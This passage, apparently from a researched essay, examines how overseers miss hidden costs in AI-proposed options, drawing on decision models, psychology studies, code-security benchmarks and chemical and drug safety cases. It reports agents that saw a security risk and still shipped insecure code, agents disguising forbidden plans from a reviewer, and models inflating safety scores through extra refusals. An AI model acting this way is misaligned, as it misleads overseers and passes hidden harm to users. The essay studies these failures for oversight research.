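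The robot can pause and ask her first, at a loss of 100 in time and effort. If she treats the request as routine, her estimate stays at 0.30 and she tells the robot to continue. The robot predicts this, so it doesn't ask.

Now suppose both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. A request then raises her estimate to 1, and she stops the grasp. The robot is unsure how she values the outcomes and thinks there is a 50% chance that she would want to stop a hazardous grasp. When there is a hazard, asking therefore gains $0.5 \times 840 - 100 = 320$ on average. Hazards occur 30% of the time, so the arrangement gains $0.30 \times 320 = 96$ per proposal compared with never asking.

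With a credible warning, asking is worthwhile if the chance that the operator would want to stop the grasp exceeds $100/840$, or about 0.12. That condition doesn't include $q$, so it no longer matters how unlikely she thought a hazard was.

Tong suggests designing the interface so that requests are rare and therefore informative. Bayes' rule gives an idea of how rare they must be. Suppose the robot always asks when there is a hazard, but also asks in a fraction $x$ of the cases where the rack is sound. A request pushes the operator's estimate past the threshold only if

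$$x < \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{840}{430}.$$

When $q$ is 0.30, this limit is about 0.84, so even a very unreliable warning would change her mind. When $q$ is 0.01, the limit is about 0.02, so a robot that raised false alarms on 3% of sound racks would fail to persuade her. This is worrying for novel options because an overseer who has never seen a kind of harm may start with a very low estimate of how likely it is.

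The operator can also learn by watching repeated runs. In Tong's example, a stack never topples with a sound rack, so one toppled stack proves that the rack is unsound. Learning takes longer when the evidence is less decisive. Let $L$ be the distance from the operator's initial estimate to the threshold, measured in log-odds, and let $\eta$ be the average evidence that each run provides when there is a hazard. Tong proves that the expected number of runs before the operator's estimate passes the threshold is at least $L/\eta$ and at most $(L + M_+)/\eta$, where $M_+$ is the most evidence for a hazard that a single outcome can provide.

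Suppose the operator starts with a 1% probability that there is a hazard, and accidents happen in 1% of runs if there is one and 0.1% if there isn't. By Tong's bounds, she then needs between 280 and 440 runs on average, with about three or four accidents during them. If a hazard makes no difference to what she observes, $\eta$ is zero and she never learns of it. A company whose importer has never been given a hostile archive is in that position.

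Tong also considers a robot that keeps asking after the operator ignores its first request. The operator then updates her beliefs and intervenes in later rounds. The robot incurs a penalty for a request that doesn't help immediately, so the expected benefit of asking must be somewhat larger than before to make it worthwhile.

All of this assumes that the robot knows about the hazard and that the operator's initial 30% is accurate. For an option nobody has tried, she has no accident rate to start from, so she has to form an impression of the risk.

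### How a confirmed benefit can outweigh an unfamiliar cost

People tend to neglect information they don't know how to interpret. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 112 students what salary they would offer two programmers. One had written 70 programs in a language called KY and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports that students who saw both candidates offered an average of $33,200 to the experienced one and $31,200 to the one with better grades. Students who saw only one candidate offered an average of $26,800 if they saw the experienced programmer and $32,700 if they saw the other. The students knew 4.9 was a good average but had little idea whether 70 programs was a lot.

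In another of Hsee's experiments, 202 students priced two CD players. One held 5 discs and had 0.003% distortion, while the other held 20 discs and had 0.01%. All the students knew that less distortion was better. Those who saw a single player offered $212 for the 5-disc player and $256 for the 20-disc player. When Hsee told other students that distortion usually ranges from 0.002% to 0.012%, the order reversed, and they offered $222 for the 5-disc player and $177 for the 20-disc player.

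Hsee and colleagues also had 294 students rate a university applicant from 0 to 10 based on the applicant's score on an unfamiliar exam. When students had no information about the range of scores, the average rating rose only from 5.1 to 5.8 as the score went from 1,100 to 1,400. When they knew the best and worst possible scores, the average rose from 3.0 to 8.3.

An overseer could easily make the same mistake with a report that gives a new importer's speed in seconds and its "reconstruction divergence" as 0.01%. She knows that lower divergence is better, but not whether 0.01% is alarming, so she may decide on speed alone. If 0.01% is excellent, she may give the importer too little credit. The participants in these experiments were students making hypothetical decisions. Experienced overseers will know what more of the numbers mean, but there may be no overseers with experience of a novel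 option.

A good impression of an option's benefits can lower people's estimate of its risks. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, asked students to rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. The students then read a short text about only the risks or only the benefits of each, and rated both again. In about half of the trials, the text shifted the rating it was meant to shift. In those trials, the other rating moved in the opposite direction 45% of the time and in the same direction 23% of the time. A text saying that nuclear power could meet growing demand for electricity contains no information about accidents, but it could still make nuclear power seem safer.

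In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Reading that a technology had high benefits lowered people's risk ratings by 0.62 points on a 10-point scale, but reading that it had low benefits did not raise them. Finucane and colleagues think people rely on a general feeling about a technology when they judge its risks or its benefits. Efendic and colleagues point out, however, that neither experiment shows whether feelings or some other kind of reasoning cause the effect.

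This shift is modest, but it can change the decision when the estimate is near the threshold. If the warehouse operator put the chance of a hazard at 36%, the grasp would have an expected value of −27 and she would stop it. An impressive demonstration of the robot's speed could lower her estimate to 30% and lead her to approve the grasp, even though the demonstration is no evidence about the bracket.

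### Wariness of the unfamiliar

People can also be wary of what they don't know, though unfamiliarity alone may not frighten them much. Slovic (1987), in *Perception of Risk*, grouped the features of hazards under two factors: how unknown a hazard is and how much dread it arouses. The university course notes *Honors 101* summarise unknown hazards as those that are new, hard to observe, slow to show their effects, or poorly understood by scientists or the people exposed to them. They associate dread with hazards that are fatal, catastrophic, involuntary or hard to reduce. Their example of an unknown hazard is genetically engineered food, and their example of a dreaded one is nuclear power. Efendic and colleagues note that dread had a major influence on how people perceived risks, while unfamiliarity was a separate and much weaker factor.

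Many novel options an AI proposes would count as unknown on this list, but that may not make overseers very cautious unless they also dread the options.

The evidence of caution is clearer for expert reviewers. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. The evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. Because the assignment was random, harsher reviewers getting more of the novel proposals can't explain this result. They also gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, which suggests that an overseer working outside her field may be too generous.

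However, a reviewer may give a low score because she doubts that the research will work, not because she has found a hidden cost. A general suspicion of novelty also lowers the scores of both good and bad novel proposals.

Suspicion can therefore leave an overseer worse off. If the true chance of a hazard is 30%, the warehouse operator would give up 49 per proposal on average by refusing all fast grasps out of fear. If the chance is 40%, refusing them would save her 78 per proposal, but she can't tell from her fear which figure is right.

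### When each tendency should dominate

These findings are compatible because the conditions differ. In a grant competition, the benefit has not yet been shown, so a reviewer who doubts it has little to weigh against her unease. The effect that Finucane and colleagues found should be strongest when the overseer has confirmed the benefit herself, as she has in the approval setting.

People can be wary of novelty only if they notice it. A new kind of reactor is obviously new, but the importer that reconstructs documents takes in archives and produces documents like any other importer, so its unfamiliar mechanism may not worry anyone. The importer is also hard to dread, because a wrong figure in a contract is much less frightening than a radiation leak.

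Time pressure should also make an overseer more likely to judge the risk from a good impression of the benefit instead of assessing it separately. In another experiment by Finucane and colleagues, 54 students rated the risks and benefits of 23 activities and technologies. The average correlation between an item's judged risk and judged benefit was −0.12 with no time limit and −0.37 when students had about five seconds per rating.

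Once someone describes a specific danger, an overseer will probably lean toward caution. In the replication, texts about high risks lowered judged benefit by 1.01 points, a larger shift than texts about benefits caused in judged risk. But someone has to know about the danger first.

So an overseer will probably be swayed more by fear when an option is openly experimental, its benefit is unproven, and a disaster is easy to imagine, as with a new engineered virus. The overseer will probably be swayed more by the benefit when an option looks routine, has passed its tests, and gets a quick review, as is often the case with AI-written code. This remains a prediction, because none of these experiments involved proposals from an AI.

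### How overseers drift into quick approval

An overseer of AI agents may have to review dozens of proposals a day. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this work gradually erodes the abilities it requires. Users who repeatedly approve agents' requests to continue stop paying close attention, which is known as "approval fatigue". In Tong's terms, the requests also lose their value as warnings, because when an agent asks before every harmless command, the overseer can't infer danger from a request.

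People also tend to accept suggestions from automated systems even when the suggestions are wrong, which is called automation bias. And they lose skills they no longer practise. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge called this an "irony of automation", because operators become less prepared to step in as the system becomes more capable. Fatigue and lost skills should matter most for unfamiliar costs. Automatic tests can still catch many familiar failures when the overseer is tired, but noticing a new kind of failure takes attention and a good understanding of the task.

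Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Companies may train or evaluate agents using people's approvals, and tired overseers are more likely to approve a proposal that sounds confident and is easy to skim. Training on those approvals would favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which are harder to review properly. Ease of approval would then become part of a proposal's visible merit, and the AI would search for it too. The loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility and don't measure it. Much of their evidence on lost skills comes from users' own reports and from studies of other AI tools.

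One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. A reply is that a search engine returns pages for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise in advance, often as part of a long plan. People also have to find out about their mistakes to adapt. An overseer may soon learn that a summary they approved was bad, but may not learn for years that they approved the two-dot flaw.

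Recommended ways to keep overseers attentive include having them record their own view before they see the agent's proposal, review related actions together, take breaks, and regularly do the underlying work without AI. Organisations can also watch for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, and plant known errors, called canaries, to see whether overseers catch them. Canaries are a good test of attention, but someone has to think of an error before planting it, so an overseer who catches every canary may still miss a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

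## Measured gaps between checked benefits and unchecked costs in AI work

To measure how many harmful side effects an overseer misses, researchers need a second set of tests that she doesn't have. Software suits this well because anyone can rerun a finished program on new inputs. Most of the evidence therefore comes from code written by AI.

### Working code with security flaws

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) made the 450 tasks in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* from 150 real vulnerabilities. They took 115 from public records, and security experts built the other 35 from flaws in their own companies' software. For each vulnerability, Wu and colleagues removed the flawed code from its project and asked an AI agent to write it again from a description of what it should do. They did this at three sizes, removing only the functions that had contained the flaw, the whole file, or a large part of the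 project.

The descriptions never mention security. Reviewers checked that every statement in them was true of both the flawed code and the repaired code, so an agent could follow the description perfectly and still recreate the flaw. After the agent finished, Wu and colleagues ran two sets of tests it had not seen. The functional tests check that the program does its job, and the security tests attack the running program. The original flawed code passes the functional tests and fails the security tests, while the repaired code passes both. Wu and colleagues also pasted the repair into the flawed code as comments, which don't affect how it runs, and dropped any task where this version passed the security tests.

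The functional tests correspond to what an ordinary overseer checks, and the security tests reveal one hidden cost. Six agents tried every task once.

| Agent | Tasks with working code | Tasks with working and secure code | Share of working code that was secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% |
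| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% |

If an overseer had approved every program that passed the functional tests, between 72% and 82% of the approved programs would have been vulnerable, depending on the agent. Choosing the agent with the best functional score wouldn't have helped, because that agent, Kimi-K3, produced working code that was vulnerable more often than any other agent's. Its lead of one task means little, and six agents are too few to estimate a correlation, but the functional scores did not reveal this difference in vulnerability.

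All six agents failed on 252 of the 450 tasks. At least one produced working, secure code on each of the other 198, but no single agent did so on more than 113, so their failures only partly overlapped. A second AI reviewing the first one's work might therefore catch some flaws, as long as it can recognise secure code.

These rates don't apply to everyday programming, because every task involves a part of a project where a serious flaw had already occurred. When choosing among public vulnerabilities, Wu and colleagues also favoured large projects and complicated repairs. The results don't show that agents are more careless than people, since the projects' original code failed the security tests on every task. However, each set of security tests checks for one known weakness, so a program that passes may have others.

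### Task size, effort and unstated rules

All six agents produced working code less often on the largest tasks than on the smallest. The share of tasks with code that both worked and was secure rose from the smallest size to the largest for three agents, including GPT-5.6-Sol (20.0% to 30.7%), and fell for the other three, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro (22.7% to 16.0%). Wu and colleagues describe security as steady or improving with size, but their figures are mixed.

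Part of the fall comes from programs that didn't work. If we count only the vulnerabilities for which an agent wrote working code at all three sizes, the rate rises for five of the six agents. Wu and colleagues suggest that the code around a small gap makes an agent more likely to reproduce the original flawed design, whereas a larger task lets it choose its own. Success at one size is weak evidence of success at the others. Even Claude Fable 5, which did best, avoided the flaw at all three sizes for only 18 of the 150 vulnerabilities.

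Working longer didn't make the code safer either. Wu and colleagues counted turns, the individual steps an agent takes. Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 took about twice as many turns as Claude Fable 5 and secured fewer tasks. Among attempts by the same agent at the same task size, the secure ones usually took about as many turns as the vulnerable ones.

In one attempt, Kimi-K3 had to rewrite a service that imports settings from an uploaded archive. It wrote 33 checks, noticed that corrupt archives raised no error, and fixed that. It passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. Its code read the uploaded files with a library's default settings, which let a malicious file run an attacker's commands on the server, and none of the 33 checks involved a malicious file.

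The type of flaw mattered far more than the amount of work. Across the six agents, these are the shares of tasks with working and secure code:

| Type of flaw | Working and secure |
|---|---|
| Memory errors, such as reading past the end of a list | 34.3% |
| Path traversal, as in the two-dot importer | 23.1% |
| Access control, such as letting a user change someone else's records | 18.3% |
| Request forgery, which makes a server fetch something it should refuse to fetch | 2.4% |
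| Information exposure | 0.7% |

Wu and colleagues attribute the order to where each defence comes from. A programmer who writes a loop carefully will check for an empty list anyway, but she can't determine which users may see which data through careful coding alone. That requires a policy, which somebody has to state or infer from how people will use the program.

In one task, for example, the agents had to write a function that fetches the content at a given address, which could be a file on the server's own disk. The real repair adds a check that the file is inside a particular folder. The task description required reading files but did not specify which ones. All six agents followed it literally and left out the check, so a user could read the server's system files.

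### When the agent knows about the risk

Requesting secure code is one way to test whether an agent fails to detect a flaw or just hasn't been asked about it. Wu and colleagues gave four of the agents all 450 tasks again, with one extra sentence requesting code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of tasks with working and secure code rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6-Sol, from 21.3% to 38.2% for GLM-5.3, and from 22.0% to 37.6% for Qwen3.8-Max, while their functional scores barely changed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's share of working and secure code rose by only about one percentage point.

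So three of the four agents could have avoided many of these flaws with almost no loss of function. But each of them still failed on more than half of the tasks, and request forgery and information exposure were almost as common as before. The agents may have known about those two flaws anyway, because a general reminder is much weaker than a specific question.

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) audited 200 applications that were live on the internet and had been built by "vibe coding", in which a user describes an application and an AI builds it. The audit found 1,186 vulnerabilities, and only 18 of the applications had none. Of the vulnerabilities, 55.5% broke a security rule that the user's request had left unstated, such as checking input before using it.

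They then chose 70 of these vulnerabilities, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent to build the same feature again. They did this three times under each of eight conditions, for 1,680 runs. The baseline was a short request from a non-expert to GPT-5.6-Terra, a mid-range model, and every other condition changed one thing.

| Condition | Runs in which the flaw came back |
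|---|---|
| Baseline | 25.7% |
| Request adds that the code should be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Agent has extra instructions on security | 11.9% |
| Request adds that the code should be well structured | 22.9% |
| Request adds that the agent should review its changes | 23.8% |
| Stronger model | 26.2% |
| Weaker model | 39.5% |
| Request is long and technically detailed | 45.7% |

The flaw came back in 434 runs in total. Deng and colleagues read the agents' working records for these runs and found that in 90 of them (20.7%) the agent explicitly recognised the risk but still delivered the insecure code. Often it added a warning, comment or recommendation instead of fixing the flaw.

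So AI systems sometimes have information about a cost that their overseer is about to miss. Christiano's idea of predicting a rating given with hindsight should help in these cases. Not all 90 costs were strictly hidden, though. If the agent left a comment about the danger, the overseer could have found it by reading the code but not by only trying the application, so the remedy is to read what the agent wrote. Deng and colleagues would go further and stop an agent from finishing until any risk it has identified is resolved.

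Deng and colleagues looked for recognition only in the runs where the flaw came back, so the 20.7% figure isn't the share of recognised risks that agents ignore. Agents may have spotted and fixed the problem in many of the other 1,246 runs. The figure also isn't the share of flaws that agents know about. An agent can know something without writing it down, and the request for production-ready code more than halved the rate of flaws without naming any of them.

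Asking the agent to review its own changes had almost no effect, and a detailed technical request made the code much less secure. Deng and colleagues say the agents followed detailed instructions more literally and used less judgement. An overseer who carefully specifies everything except security may therefore get a less secure program than one who writes two casual sentences. All of these runs used models from one family and tested flaws that an agent had already produced once, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

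### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

Functional tests can miss more than security flaws. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a broader comparison based on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source software projects. An issue counts as solved if an AI's patch passes a set of automatic tests.

METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, to review 296 patches written by AI, most of which had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already accepted, and they didn't know which patches were written by AI. They approved only 68% of the human patches, which shows how much reviewers' decisions vary.

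To allow for this, METR expressed each model's approval rate as a fraction of the human one, so 34% became 50%. The adjusted approval rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the models' automatic test scores, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. Even with the adjustment, roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would have failed review.

That gap combines hidden costs with other failures, because the maintainers rejected patches for different reasons. Some patches worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which makes the project harder to maintain. Some did not fix the issue at all, so the tests had overstated their benefit rather than missed a side effect. Others fixed the issue but broke something else in the project, and these are the clearest examples of harmful side effects.

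The reasons patches failed changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would once have failed the tests failed only on quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved the quality. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* emphasised that functional errors still accounted for many of the rejections.

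Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI has pointed out that tests taken from a project's history often check for one particular change and may reject other valid solutions. METR had maintainers review some patches that had failed the tests and found valid ones for only 1 of 27 issues.

METR cautions that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The maintainers came from only three projects, worked without their usual automatic checks, and may have recognised some of the old human patches. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is older than any of the agents that Wu and colleagues tested, so the gap may well be different now. METR saw some signs that the gap was widening over time, but these largely disappeared when it counted only the models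 that had been the best available at their release.

### A search for safer models

None of the experiments so far picked the best of many attempts. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports an experiment much closer to a search for measurable benefits. Teams of AI agents looked for ways to train small language models to show less of a given bad behaviour. The ten behaviours included deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). The agents proposed a training method, saw how the trained model scored on three to five benchmarks for the target behaviour, and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

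For all ten behaviours, the top method the search found also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Anthropic, the AI company behind the study, reports that the methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score.

Chen and colleagues only partly checked whether a method damaged other behaviours. A method had to pass tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. But in the main experiments they did not test whether a method that reduced deception, for example, had made the model more sycophantic. They acknowledge that a new failure could have appeared without affecting the score.

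Even the abilities they tested may have suffered. The rule rejected a method only when the drop was statistically clear, so a loss of around 11 points could get through. Scores for following instructions fell under the chosen method in all ten cases, and in five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of these drops could be chance, but if rises and falls were equally likely and independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times. That figure is rough because the ten cases share some models and test questions, but chance is still not a convincing explanation. In its summary, Anthropic describes the fixes as leaving capabilities intact, but acknowledges that they may have harmed abilities nobody measured.

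Chen and colleagues then ran two week-long searches on larger models with much stricter checks. These searches scored ten kinds of harmful behaviour together and rejected any method that made the model clearly worse on one of them or more inclined to refuse harmless requests. Reducing one harmful behaviour rarely made another clearly worse. The rule against this rejected 2 of 340 trained models in the first search and none of 227 in the second.

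In both searches, the highest-scoring models failed the check on refusals. In the first, the best model overall scored 48.0 for safety, while the best that passed every check scored 21.6. Every model that scored between those two also failed the refusal check. In the second, all 12 models that outscored the eventual winner refused more than the rules allowed. The increase in refusals could be small. On a scale from 1 (no unjustified refusals) to 10 (the worst), the model that scored 48.0 averaged 1.87, compared with 1.01 before training.

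Without the check on refusals, both searches would have picked one of these models, and in the first search the winner's safety score would have looked more than twice as good. The selection formula predicts this when hidden costs rise with visible merit among the top candidates. Chen and colleagues caught the problem because they had expected that refusing more would be the easiest way for a model to look safe.

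The researchers also looked for deliberate cheating. Of the 1,601 methods that agents proposed in the main experiments, a monitor that read the agents' reasoning found cheating in 39. In 8 of these, or about 0.5% of all proposals, the agent had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer that approved proposals. This figure excludes any concealment the monitor could not detect.

### Ordinary options and known costs

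Hardly any of the options in these studies were novel. Wu and colleagues asked agents to rebuild existing software, and the issues in METR's study needed short repairs, which were about 17 lines long when humans wrote them. In the search by Chen and colleagues, 98% of the proposals for reducing sycophancy used the same published technique. Familiarity sometimes caused the flaws, as security experts found when they examined 120 failed attempts from Wu and colleagues' benchmark. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced a project's published code from memory, including its flaw.

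So an overseer can miss a great deal even when nothing about an option is new. These studies don't show whether she misses more when the option is new. The closest thing to a test is a pair of extra searches in which Chen and colleagues approved only methods that an AI judge rated as surprising. On the benchmarks, the winning methods did at least as well as the ordinary ones. In simulated conversations, the surprising method was much better than the ordinary one at reducing power-seeking and worse at reducing sycophancy. But those conversations tested only for the behaviour that the method was meant to fix, so they measured how well the benefit held up in new situations and did not measure side effects.

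The studies could also count only side effects that someone already knew how to test for. Wu and colleagues began with flaws that people had found and fixed, and Deng and colleagues had their auditors look for recognised kinds of vulnerability. Chen and colleagues chose behaviours with established benchmarks partly because flawed human judgement could let errors through where there were none. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that, without such benchmarks, AI-run safety research could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor other AIs notice, even if no AI is trying to sabotage it.

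## Whether novel options carry more unnoticed harm

People who call novel options risky may mean any of three things. Novel options might do more harm on average than familiar ones. The harm might vary more, so that novel options include both more disasters and more unexpectedly good outcomes. Or harm might be equally common and severe in both, but the overseer's checks catch less of it in novel options. Each claim could be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

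### When checks catch less

If an overseer's checks are weaker for novel options, she will let more harm through from them, even if they are no more harmful than familiar ones. Suppose she reviews 100 familiar options and 100 novel ones, and 20 in each group have a harmful side effect of the same size. She catches 90% of these side effects in familiar options but only 30% in novel ones, and rejects every option where she catches one. She therefore misses 2 harmful side effects in the familiar group and 14 in the novel group.

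| | Familiar options | Novel options |
|---|---|---|
| Options with a harmful side effect | 20 | 20 |
| Options she rejects | 18 | 6 |
| Options she approves | 82 | 94 |
| Approved options with a hidden cost | 2 | 14 |
| Share of approved options with a hidden cost | 2.4% | 14.9% |

An approved novel option is about six times as likely to have a hidden cost, even though harmful side effects are equally common and equally bad in both groups. In general, if a fraction $p$ of options have a harmful side effect and the checks catch a fraction $d$ of these, the share of approved options with a hidden cost is

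$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}.$$

Novel options would have to be much safer to make up for this. If only 10 in 100 had a harmful side effect, she would catch 3 and approve the other 97, including 7 (7.2%) with a harmful side effect she had missed. For that share to fall to 2.4%, fewer than 4 in 100 of the novel options proposed could have a harmful side effect.

She would also get the wrong impression from her own records. She rejected 18 familiar options for harmful side effects and only 6 novel ones, so anyone who judged by rejections would think the novel options were three times as safe. She could correct this impression only by following up on the options she approved.

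### When harm varies more

Higher average harm is bad, but a wider spread of possible harm can be useful. Suppose a company chooses between two tools that each bring 3 units of benefit a year for ten years. The familiar tool does 2 units of harm a year. The novel tool is equally likely to do no harm or 4 units a year. Over ten years, each tool has an average net value of 10 units.

If the company can see after one year how much harm the novel tool does, it will keep a good one and drop a bad one. A good one gains 30 over ten years and a bad one loses only 1, so the average is 14.5. If the harm stays hidden, the company keeps the tool either way and the average remains 10. So variety benefits people who can recognise and abandon their failures, which they cannot do while the harm is hidden.

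In the selection formula, a wider spread of hidden harm also makes search more damaging if hidden harm tends to rise with visible merit. And dropping a bad tool after a year does not undo any permanent damage it has already done.

### Why changing things at random usually makes them worse

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) gives a reason to expect novel options to do more harm on average. People have spent a long time arranging their surroundings to suit themselves, so the world a robot enters already reflects much of what they want. An action that disturbs it is therefore more likely to spoil something than inaction is.

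In their main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to tell it not to break the vase on the way. The robot can work this out from the vase itself. Alice has been walking around the room for some time, and if she didn't care about the vase, she would probably have knocked it over by now. The robot therefore looks for the preferences $\theta$ that make the present state $s_0$ most likely:

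$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta} \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta),$$

where the probability takes account of all the ways Alice could have acted before the robot arrived. With invented numbers, suppose a careless person would have a 50% chance of breaking the vase each day and a careful person would never break it. After ten days, an intact vase is about 1,000 times as likely if Alice is careful.

Shah and colleagues tested the method in small simulated worlds and assumed, for simplicity, that the robot knew how each world worked. The robot spared the vase and a fragile toy train. In another world, where it had no assigned task, it saw apples in a basket and harvested more.

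It failed in a room where the vase stood far from any route Alice would sensibly have taken. She would have left the vase intact even if she didn't care about it, so its being intact was no evidence that she did, and the robot walked through it.

When people could have disturbed something and chose not to, an overseer can infer that it may be worth leaving alone. But an option that works in a new way can easily affect something that nobody has ever needed to protect. A century ago, for instance, no custom protected the ozone layer, because nobody was yet selling the refrigerants that damage it. In such cases, an overseer can learn little from the current state of the world about what to leave alone, even if disturbing it would matter a great deal.

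The argument is weaker for an AI's options than for random changes, because an AI picks its options for some benefit. It also counts against any large change, even one that people have made many times before. Familiar options do have an advantage, because people have had time to adapt to them or give them up. The present state may also need upkeep. In one of the simulated worlds, the toy train stopped unless someone replaced its batteries, so a robot that left everything alone would have let the train stop.

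### New combinations in patents

In *Recombinant Uncertainty in Technological Search*, Fleming (2001) argues that invention is uncertain because inventors use unfamiliar components and combinations. In his view, these experiments produce inventions that are less useful on average but more variable, with more failures and more breakthroughs. He tested this on patents, using citations to measure success, and found that new combinations were more variable.

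Beyond a certain point, more reuse of a component was associated with more variable results, although he had predicted more consistent ones. This may be because inventors put a well-known component to uses further and further from its original one. Whatever the reason, an overseer shouldn't assume that an option is predictable because she recognises all its components.

Citations measure how much later inventors drew on a patent, not how much harm the invention did, so leaded petrol would score well despite its harm. Fleming's results are therefore about merit. They support a wider spread of hidden harm among novel options only if harm varies in a similar way. That seems plausible, since an inventor who can't predict how well a combination will work probably can't predict its side effects either, but Fleming did not test it.

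### Harms in familiar options

The case for familiar options is that people have already weeded out the bad ones, but they can do this only for harms that they notice and trace to a cause. A familiar option could have done slow damage for decades without anyone making the connection, or people might have come to regard its harm as normal. For example, the programs behind the secure-coding benchmark had serious flaws while they were in real use.

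An AI may also propose a novel option because the familiar one does harm. Suppose the familiar option does 10 units of harm that everyone takes for granted, and the novel one has an expected hidden harm of 6. An overseer who rejects the novel option because its harms are unknown then accepts 4 more units of expected harm. She should compare the total harm of the two options rather than compare the novel option's harm with zero.

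The chemical bisphenol A (BPA) illustrates both points. Manufacturers used it in plastics, food packaging and thermal paper, the kind used for till receipts. It can disrupt the body's hormones, partly by imitating oestrogen. Although BPA was a familiar material, more than 75 studies in people had linked exposure to it with health problems by the time of Rochester and Bolden's review *Bisphenol S and F* (2015).

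In December 2016, the European Union decided to ban BPA in thermal paper from January 2020, except in trace amounts. Many manufacturers switched to bisphenol S (BPS), a close chemical relative. According to Chemycal's *Bisphenol S has replaced bisphenol A in thermal paper*, a survey by the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) found that companies put 187,000 tonnes of BPS-based thermal paper on the EU market in 2019. The agency expected BPS to account for 61% of the market by 2022, but its projections assumed a complete switch to BPS, according to ECHA's *The use of bisphenol A and its alternatives in thermal paper*.

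BPS turned out to have similar problems. An ECHA committee agreed that it was toxic for reproduction and disrupted hormones, and the agency added it to its candidate list of substances of very high concern in January 2023, three years after the BPA ban took effect.

BPS had looked better partly because few people had studied it. Rochester and Bolden found only four studies of BPS in living animals, one of them on water fleas. In laboratory tests, its oestrogenic potency averaged about a third of BPA's, with results ranging from 1% to 90%. Researchers had already found BPS in the urine of 78 out of 100 American adults. Rochester and Bolden call replacements that may be as harmful as the original "regrettable substitutions", and add that many replacement chemicals are sold untested.

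*Regrettable Substitutes and the Brain* (2024) calls the "BPA-free" label deceptive because shoppers can't tell from it that a less well understood relative may have replaced BPA. In effect, the label made the absence of one known hazard a selling point. It is less clear whether the switch increased total harm. *Bisphenol S in Food Causes Hormonal and Obesogenic Effects*, a 2020 literature review, concludes that BPS is probably worse than BPA for the reproductive system. But it found mixed results for the nervous system, and BPS seemed less likely than other bisphenols to damage DNA or weaken the immune system.

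Some people had also anticipated the danger. In January 2017 the French institute Ineris reported a plan for ECHA to monitor the use of BPS to prevent an "inappropriate substitution" (*Restriction of bisphenol A in thermal papers*). Experts suspected BPS because it resembled BPA. A replacement from an unrelated family of chemicals might have been safer, but experts would have had fewer clues about what to test for.

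A case like this shows that a substitution can go wrong, but it doesn't show how often that happens. People write reviews about regrettable substitutions and rarely about uneventful ones. To estimate that rate, researchers need to follow a whole group of new options, including those that turn out well.

### How often new medicines turn out to have unnoticed risks

Drugs allow the most direct test, because regulators approve them on evidence from trials and then keep collecting reports of harm once patients are taking them. Researchers can therefore count the serious risks discovered only after approval, and compare "first in class" drugs, which are the first to use a particular mechanism, with drugs that work like existing ones.

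*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) gives a base rate from the 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 71 (32%) later received an FDA safety communication or a boxed warning (the FDA's most prominent kind), or were withdrawn for safety reasons. The median time from approval to the first such event was 4.2 years. Only 3 of the 123 events were withdrawals, so newly found risks usually changed how doctors used a drug without removing it from the market.

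"Novel" here means newly approved, so the figure covers drugs with both old and new mechanisms. The study also found that later safety events were 3.8 times as frequent among psychiatric drugs and 2.2 times as frequent among drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA grants on early signs of benefit. They were 1.9 times as frequent among drugs approved close to the FDA's deadline. That would fit with hurried reviewers missing more, although drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest, perhaps because the FDA was quick when the evidence was clear.

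### Comparing innovative drugs with ordinary ones

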